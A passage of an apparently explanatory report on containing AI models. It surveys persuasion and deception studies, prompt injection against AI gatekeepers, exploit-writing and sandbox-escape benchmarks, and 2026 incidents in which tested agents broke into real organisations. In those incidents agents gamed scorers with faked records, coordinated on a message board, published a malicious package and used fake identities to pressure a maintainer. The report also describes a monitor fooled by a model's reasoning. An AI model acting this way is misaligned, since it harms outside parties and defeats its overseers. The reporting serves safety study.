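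When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human partner did. When the answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Many of those answers would have been wrong anyway, because people who took the quiz alone made mistakes 30% of the time. Compared with that group, deception by Claude raised the error rate by about 15 percentage points, and deception by a person raised it by about eight.

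Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about four on the tenth according to the fitted trend, while the human persuaders stayed about as persuasive throughout. When Claude argued for a wrong answer and quiz takers remained confident of the right one, they followed its advice less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. When a human persuader failed in the same way, quiz takers followed that person's advice almost as often as before. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues found that the model was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, though it was still better than they were at deceiving quiz takers.

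Newer models have done better against stronger opponents. In an August 2025 trial, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found each of four leading models more persuasive than the human comparison on immigration. The most demanding test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with models or with people who had strong incentives to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

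In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the average shift relative to people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
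| The best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

None of the individual persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably better than the models. When the researchers limited a model to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half, it lost its lead and did no better than the coached debaters. The limits reduced the number of checkable factual claims models made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. A developer could impose similar limits on a contained model, but it would still be as persuasive as a very good debater and would be much less useful.

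The number of claims seemed to matter more than their accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. An operator who reviews a long technical justification may have the same difficulty noticing false claims.

Most of the persuasive effect wears off. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 people, found that 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month. In the later trial, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading would do more to protect a society from lasting changes of opinion than to protect a sandbox, because an operator can open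 a network route in seconds, before the effect wears off.

### From changing an answer to breaking a rule

Participants in these studies were free to change their minds and lost little or nothing if they did. An operator, by contrast, has instructions to refuse certain requests, knows the model may be trying to influence the decision, and can expect an investigation if something goes wrong. The participants were also mostly American and British volunteers discussing public policy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticises this research generally for being so narrow.

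The same shift in opinion can change the chance of action by very different amounts. Suppose operators' willingness to grant an exception averages 20 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 15, and a conversation adds 13 points. If operators act once their willingness passes 50, the share who do so rises from about 2% to 13%. If they act only above 80, it rises from about 3 in 100,000 to 90 in 100,000. The model is equally persuasive in both cases, but after the conversation the second group is about 150 times less likely to give in, because strict rules and serious consequences have raised its threshold.

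Experiments that measure actions resemble the operator's decision a little more closely. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the debaters' trial, a model persuaded people to give an extra 21% of a £1 bonus to charity, while professional fundraisers persuaded people to give an extra 7%. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, gave 2,012 people a choice of books. Between 22% and 61% picked a sponsored one, depending on the experimental condition, compared with the 20% expected from random choice.

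These results show that models can change what people do as well as what they say they believe. But signing a petition is easy and legitimate, and the petition experiments suggest that an AI's effect on opinions is a poor guide to its effect on actions. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause. If operators are similar, one who already thinks a restriction is pointless may be at greater risk than one who understands why it exists. Developers could usefully check for this when selecting and training operators.

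People could become more or less easily persuaded by a model over time. The quiz takers learned to discount a model that argued for wrong answers about half the time. But operators might come to trust a model whose advice was usually good, a case the quiz experiment doesn't cover.

### When the gatekeeper is an AI agent

A developer could use another AI model as the gatekeeper. A model doesn't get tired and can read every request, but it might still be open to social engineering. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 320 simulated tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, in which an agent manages a user's payments, messages, work files and other accounts. An attacker, played by GPT-5.4, can only send messages to the agent. The attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or gives away sensitive information.

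In half the tasks, the agent can check the attacker's story with people who will tell the truth. In a quarter, it can't reach anyone, and in the other quarter, accomplices confirm the lie. The table gives success rates for some of the models. The middle column shows the rates when the attacker also uses prompt injection, which is text in the attacker's messages written to look like an instruction to the model.

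| Agent | Chinese tasks | Chinese tasks with prompt injection | English tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% |

The safety prompt behind the 0.6% result, a set of written warnings added to the agent's instructions, still left GPT-5.4 open to 16% of the English attacks and 45% of the Chinese attacks that included prompt injection. In a separate test, the agent refused 55% of legitimate requests with the prompt, up from 45% without it, and staff who had to work with such a gatekeeper would soon look for a way around it.

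Agents seldom checked what they were told. In the Chinese tasks, the 11 models carried out on average only about 14.5% of the checks the situation called for, and none carried out as many as a third. Attacks succeeded much more often when checking was impossible. Agents also reported actions they had never taken, such as calling the police, so a developer should rely on logs of what a gatekeeper did rather than on its own account.

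Training helped the small model, Qwen3-8B, more than warnings did. After training against an attacker that kept adapting, it gave in to 38.8% of the Chinese attacks instead of 84.3%, and it refused only 5% of legitimate requests. A 38.8% failure rate is still far too high for a gatekeeper that a model can approach repeatedly.

These agents were personal assistants, and a model built only to review requests might resist better. The attacks also relied on plans people had written with advice from fraud specialists. When He and colleagues had models devise the attacks instead, the best of them succeeded against Qwen3-8B only 31.3% of the time. A contained model would have to make its own plan, so the rates in the table may overstate what the tested models could achieve alone. There was no human comparison group, so it is unclear whether a person in the agent's position would have done better.

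### Two trained people and one request

Many containment plans would require two people to approve a risky change. If a model has a chance *p* of persuading each of two trained operators, and their decisions have correlation *r*, the chance that both approve is *p*² + *r p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 10%, this chance is 1% if the decisions are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if the operators always agree. Depending on the correlation, a second approver could remove anywhere from none to nine tenths of the risk. The same formula applies to two AI gatekeepers, and two copies of one model would probably make many of the same mistakes.

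None of these experiments measured either number for trained staff, or a model's success rate against trained staff under a two-person rule. The AI-box games were designed with one gatekeeper. Yudkowsky suggested in 2002 that someone try a committee whose members would all have to agree, but said he didn't have time to run such games himself.

To show with 95% confidence that persuasion succeeds less than 1% of the time, a developer would need about 300 independent attempts with no successes. Five operators form ten pairs, so each pair would have to face 30 attempts. Those attempts wouldn't be fully independent, and operators who knew about the test would probably be more suspicious than usual.

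## Tests of AI models against software and sandboxes

Testers can reset a computer after each attack and repeat it, which they can't do with human operators. Tests against software are therefore far more common than tests of persuasion. They measure four abilities: finding a flaw, using it to gain access, carrying an intrusion through many steps, and getting out of an isolated environment. A model may be good at some of these and poor at others.

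### Finding flaws

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of the 1,829 published flaws in the company's own benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Both models' training data may have included descriptions of some of these flaws, so the benchmark probably overstates how well the models find new ones.

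Previously unreported flaws are better evidence. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 of them in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Epoch AI, a research group, found more than 3.5 times as many public reports of high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026 as in any month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview that April. Some of the increase came from more people looking, since Anthropic and OpenAI both started programmes to find flaws before criminals did. The reports also vary in quality. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* warns that the model's own severity ratings would have put some flaws at the top of the repair queue that didn't belong there.

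Sandboxes use the same kinds of open-source software, so a developer has more fixes to install than before. The repair times Verizon reported show that companies were already slow to install fixes in 2025.

### Turning a flaw into access

Many flaws only make a program crash, and writing an exploit that lets an intruder run commands takes much more work.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this ability. The test has 898 tasks based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and retrieve a secret value. An attempt counts as a success only if the model used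 the intended flaw.

The researchers first switched off the standard defences that make exploits harder to write. They then switched the defences back on and repeated the tasks each model had solved. The last column of the table shows the cost of all 898 attempts divided by the number of successes.

| Model | Successes without defences | Successes with defences | Average cost per attempt | Cost per success, without defences |
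|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | Not published | Not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | $9.02 | $675 |

The best model solved 17% of the tasks, but it got in more often than that. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret value 226 times and GPT-5.5 210 times, often through a different flaw from the one in the task. Sometimes they found a more useful flaw nearby, and occasionally they abandoned the assigned flaw as a dead end and searched for another. These counts are more relevant to containment than the solve rate because they measure how often a model got in.

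The time limit also reduced the number of tasks Mythos Preview solved. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, it kept solving tasks well after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

These results date from May 2026, and Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Two other tests of Mythos Preview show how much its score depends on the task. In *ExploitBench* (2026), the model ran code of its choice by exploiting 18 of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the publicly available models stalled at earlier stages. Anthropic's own test allowed five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts, and Opus 4.6 did so in two. However, Help Net Security notes that every attempt started from a known crash and that Anthropic had removed the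 browser's outer defences.

### Completing a whole intrusion

An intruder usually needs several steps after the first exploit, such as finding credentials and moving to other machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models carry out these multi-step attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a planned chain of weaknesses. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model did significantly better on such attacks than earlier models.

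A month later AISI tested a newer version. It completed a 32-step range called "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and another range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%.

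The ranges start after initial access, as a contained model does. But AISI says the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. In CISA's exercise at the water operator, analysts disconnected the compromised machines within 20 minutes. A model that needs hours and sets off many alerts could complete a range and still fail on that operator's network.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newest models are beginning to exceed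 what the tests can measure, so AISI can't yet tell whether progress has sped up for good.

### Getting out of a sandbox

The container-escape test by Marchand and colleagues comes closest to testing a contained model. A container is a lightweight sandbox that shares the host computer's kernel. The model can run commands inside the container and has to read a file outside it. Each of the 18 tasks includes a deliberate weakness. Four of the weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the software that runs containers or its settings, and six are in the kernel. The model is told to escape, but not which weakness the task contains.

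The models available in late 2025 succeeded in about half of their attempts at best. They did well on common misconfigurations, which a security professional could exploit in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium difficulty and in none at the two hardest levels.

Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed 14 times, so if it made all 90 planned attempts, it succeeded in about 84% of them. Each time it failed, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the model had crashed it while trying an exploit. Such a crash would end the attempt, and a developer would probably notice it.

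Part of this improvement came from a larger budget. Marchand and colleagues gave the newer models up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, 40 times the original limit. In the original runs, success rose steadily each time the budget was multiplied. A developer who tests a sandbox with short attempts may therefore miss an escape that a long-running agent would find.

All of these rates apply only to containers that have a weakness. They show how likely a model is to exploit one, but a developer also needs to know how often real sandboxes have one, which no benchmark measures. Anthropic reports at least one case, in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a sandbox flaw during external testing to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

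### Whether a model uses an opening

Most of these tests tell the model to break in. Nobody gives it that instruction in ordinary work, so the risk also depends on whether the model uses an opening it happens to find.

Anthropic measured how often models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5, released in June, in 39%. The figures probably come from a test that *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes. The test gives models routine tasks and puts something that would help finish them outside the sandbox.

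These percentages combine ability and inclination, because a model has to notice the opening and then decide to use it. Weakening the sandbox makes the opening easy to notice, so most of the difference between models is probably in inclination. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is certainly not due to weaker skills, given how well Mythos 5.2 finds flaws. Instructions also affect inclination. With simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, O’Rahilly and Kaviani cut the rate at which models reached outside it by up to 96%.

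Mythos 5's high rate doesn't seem limited to Anthropic's scenarios. It also took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs at AISI, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The lower figures are still not negligible. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, though they rarely then behaved in misaligned ways. If a model had an independent 3.1% chance of using outside credentials or files in each session, the chance of it doing so at least once would be about 50% over 22 sessions. Most real sandboxes are less tempting than those in the test, but a developer may run thousands of sessions a day.

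### How well the tests predict real behaviour

#### Known and unknown flaws

Nearly all the exploitation tests use known flaws, because testers need to be sure a task can be solved. A well-maintained sandbox has no known flaws, so a model would first have to find a new one. Marchand and colleagues measured how much finding the flaw matters by telling some models which weakness was present. The hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5 once it had a large enough budget.

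Anthropic's disclosures show that models can find new flaws. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that several OpenAI models used a zero-day to escape an isolated test environment. There is no figure for how many attempts a model needs to escape a fully patched sandbox.

#### Disabled safeguards

Laboratories usually switch off their safeguards for these tests, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the same model. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits in ExploitGym, and in 88% of the tasks the filters stopped it before it took any action. However, testing without safeguards is often appropriate for studying containment, because a developer may run a new model internally before adding any filters.

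A model may still refuse tasks when the filters are switched off, as GPT-5.4 did with 36 of the ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5 at escaping containers, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before its budget ran out. Some low scores therefore result from models refusing or stopping early, so developers shouldn't assume that a low-scoring model lacks the skill.

#### Models that suspect a test

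Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This matters most for tests of inclination. Suppose a model never uses outside credentials when it believes it is being tested. If it believed this in half of the scenarios, an overall rate of 3.1% would mean a rate of 6.2% in the other half. If it believed this in nine tenths of them, the rate in the remaining tenth would be 31%, not far below Mythos 5's. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and it may behave well either way, so these figures only illustrate how much the rate could change. Tests of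 ability are less sensitive to this because the model has been told to break in and has less reason to hold back, though it could still underperform on purpose.

### How far the price has fallen

In ExploitGym, a working exploit cost $423 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and $259 with GPT-5.5, a fall of 39%, and the newer model solved more than twice as many tasks. Exploits cost more when the standard defences are on. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 21 tasks with them on, and each success would have cost about $1,500 if the model had also failed every task that it failed without them and each attempt had cost the same.

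The fall in cost per exploit between Anthropic's models is harder to put in dollars, because Wang and colleagues give no cost for Mythos Preview. If it cost ten times as much per attempt as Opus 4.6, the cost of a Firefox exploit would still have fallen about ninefold, but the cost of an average ExploitGym exploit would have barely changed. Anthropic now charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At those prices, an attempt that used 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000, before any discount for text the model rereads.

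Original expert work costs far more. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, effectively halved the scheme's key strength in 60 hours for about $100,000. That is almost $1,700 an hour, more than most human experts charge, but experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, so the saving was in time. The example involves a mathematical weakness rather than a flaw in running software, and it is already several model versions old.

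The developer pays for the computing power a contained model uses, including any it uses to try to escape. The developer would probably notice an unexplained bill of $100,000, but could easily miss an extra $1,500 in the cost of a long coding task. Falling prices therefore make escape attempts harder to spot from spending alone.

The tests also help predict what outsiders could do, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's filters. AISI's internal tests in 2025 put these models six to ten months behind the best closed ones. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the more recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October 2026, gave the estimate in its title. A developer can treat the lag as a rough warning period. If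 a closed model learns to break one kind of sandbox, outsiders may be able to do the same with an open-weight model about half a year later.

No comparable series exists for attacks on people. The best click rate for tailored AI emails comes from a single experiment with a 2024 model, and the topics, participants and human opponents in the persuasion trials differed between studies. Nobody has had successive models make the same request of trained operators and recorded each model's success rate and cost. The cost of attacking software has fallen quickly, at least for known flaws, but there is no way to tell whether it has fallen faster than the cost of persuading an operator.

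## AI agents that reached real systems during tests in 2026

In the tests described so far, the testers had planted or chosen the weakness. In 2026, models being tested also attacked real organisations that were not part of any test. OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, Anthropic on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 4 August.

The most serious cases all happened during cybersecurity evaluations. In these tests, the tester gives an agent (a model that can run commands by itself for hours) a practice target to break into. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a secret value called a flag. The testers had switched off the models' misuse filters, as is usual in such tests.

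### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI later reconstructed the events in a technical report.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the set of 898 exploit-writing tasks. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but all of them could reach an internal package server, which stored copies of public software for agents to install. That server could reach the internet.

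Agents had begun misusing the server two months earlier, during training. In May, some had tasks that depended on files they couldn't get, and they left notes on the server asking other agents for help. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so leaving a note required no exploit. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of the notes and the forbidden internet access.

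On 26 June, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw and gained administrator rights on the server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

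Heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the server late on 4 July. Staff then discovered that agents had administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline and rebuilt it, blocking the flaw and removing the shared login. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or what it meant. Testing resumed on 7 July. Within about a day agents were on the internet again, and they later exploited more unknown flaws in the server.

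On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on a new message board. The agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers less than 13 hours after first running commands on one of its servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

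Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff back to ExploitGym. This time agents had broken into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own breach.

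METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack quickly joined it. A developer who runs many copies of a model therefore can't treat each copy as a separate, small risk, because one agent's discovery can spread to hundreds of others within hours.

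Most of the agents on the board were trying to pass a test they could not pass honestly. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents aimed to fool the program that scored them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked.

### Anthropic's four incidents

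After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. It found that in six runs, which it grouped into three incidents, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had built the environments for all six. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments misconfigured, with access to the internet. The models didn't need to exploit any flaw in the sandbox to get out.

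In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name resembled that of a real one. In four runs, it struggled with the practice target, found the real company online, and attacked it instead. It obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data from the company's live database. In at least one run, it also appears to have deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, hoping that its fictional target would install it. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then argued that the internet it could see was simulated. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that routinely examine new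 packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

The third incident involved an unreleased research model. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model scanned about 9,000 addresses looking for it. The model broke into a real company's systems using exposed credentials and a common type of software flaw. It stopped when it recognised the company's name.

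Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it was able to reach had not noticed anything.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some runs with internet access that it had not checked in its first review. They included a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a mistake in the test software kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it got into another organisation's machine, found a password in a file, gained administrator access, and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It now counts seven runs in four incidents.

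#### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up. It said the models took real systems to be part of the exercise because they had been told there was no internet. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It now identifies two faults in the models themselves. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep going even when someone could be harmed.

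The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the outputs that the model had received during its run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly judged only about 1% to be real. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might be real, but took the harmful steps about as often as before. It refrained from uploading the package to the public internet only when it was told outright that it was dealing with the public internet.

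Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When researchers interrupted the replayed run with questions, 89% of the time it answered that the company was real, but 75% of the time it also answered that it had permission to access the company's system. In about 69% of unaltered replays, it took some action against the real company. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. None of the original prompts specified which systems were off limits.

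The research model's decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

These findings add to the July explanation but don't replace it. A closed connection would have prevented all four incidents, however badly the models reasoned. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

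#### Milder cases in earlier reports

Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a business evaluation after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials.

Anthropic considers the four incidents more severe than those cases, but not a new kind of failure. Its testing before release had produced no sign of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of being simulated and no permitted solution.

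### The UK institute's agents and the maintainer

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the only case in which the agents were meant to have internet access. They needed it to download tools, and AISI wanted to test them under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI did 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

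A single agent took most of the actions as part of one sustained effort. It proposed adding malicious code to a real open-source project, looked up the project's maintainers, and invented several online identities to press one of them to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

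Using invented identities to pressure a maintainer resembles the XZ Utils attack. But that attacker spent more than two years earning trust, while all the activity AISI found took place within about three days.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious proposal, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. The evaluation itself had no monitoring, and the alert came from a general system for spotting unusual traffic.

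AISI found no agent that tried to break out of its sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. Agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI has not determined when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

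### The incidents compared

The table lists Anthropic's four incidents separately.

| Case | How outside access arose | What the agents used next | Was a person deceived? | What stopped them | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in a package server | Exposed credentials and flaws at Hugging Face | No such case reported | Hugging Face cut off access | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 19 and 20 July |
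| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Misconfiguration | Basic weaknesses in a company's web application | No | The company's system stopped responding | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Misconfiguration | A malicious package, then leaked credentials | No, automated scanners installed the package | PyPI removed the package, and the session timed out | PyPI's checks within about an hour, Anthropic on 24 July |
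| Anthropic, research model | Misconfiguration | Exposed credentials and a common software flaw | No | The model stopped by itself | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Misconfiguration | A password in a file | No | The run used up its budget | Anthropic, in August, about seven months later |
| AISI | Intended | Malicious code and false identities | An agent tried, but the maintainer refused | The maintainer's refusal, then staff ending the runs | AISI, on 28 July |

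Misconfiguration appears in four of the six rows, but all four incidents were in environments from the same partner, so they are not independent evidence. The six cases come from three organisations' set-ups. Agents gained outside access through software flaws at OpenAI, an unintended opening at Anthropic, and a deliberate permission at AISI. Three set-ups are too few to say which route is most common.

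Once the models could reach other organisations, they relied heavily on exposed or poorly protected credentials. Verizon's figures show that human intruders also abuse credentials after the first step of a breach. Finding new flaws was essential in OpenAI's case, but Anthropic's models got into real companies using basic techniques.

The column on what stopped the agents is the most worrying. The tester's staff did not end the intrusion in any of the five cases where agents broke into another organisation. Hugging Face removed the agents itself, and Anthropic's runs ended for reasons unrelated to anyone noticing. AISI was the only tester whose staff stopped agents that were still acting against outsiders.

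### Whether a model talked its way out

No operator in these accounts gave a model access because the model had asked for it or misled them, but the models had almost no opportunity to persuade anyone. In Anthropic's runs, the model alternated between reasoning and commands without any human messages in between, and the agents at OpenAI and AISI also worked through their tasks automatically. These accounts therefore provide very little evidence about how an operator would have responded to persuasion or how important persuasion is as an escape channel.

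When an agent at AISI needed an open-source maintainer's approval, it tried to manipulate the maintainer. The maintainer's refusal is encouraging, but one refusal is compatible with almost any success rate, since even a method that works nine times out of ten sometimes fails. The maintainer's position also differed from an operator's. Open-source maintainers regularly review code from strangers and have reasons to be suspicious, whereas an operator may have worked with a model for months.

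Agents came close to deceiving staff in two ways during the Hugging Face attack. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to the company's private code, and Wijk and colleagues found that it had described the change as harmless. The change never became part of the product. Agents also obtained working credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging service, which might have let them write to employees while posing as a colleague. OpenAI's account includes no such message.

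Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained commands or results that an agent had faked, in what appeared to be small trials. The agents' written reasoning was about misleading the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to thwart human reviewers. The faked records could still have misled a reviewer who relied on them.

Persuasion worked better on other models. On OpenAI's message board, some agents pressed others to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, and in many cases they succeeded. Anthropic researchers tested whether an AI monitor that reads transcripts after the fact would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated convinced the monitor too. When the researchers showed it only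 the actions and their results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about half.

People also gave those claims too much weight. Anthropic's July explanation relied on the models' statements about what they believed, and the company corrected it only after six weeks of further analysis. The runs were already over, so the mistake gave no model any access, and there is no sign that Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning to influence investigators. But the mistake shows how a model's reasoning could mislead an operator who reads it before approving a request, even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

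### The decisions people made

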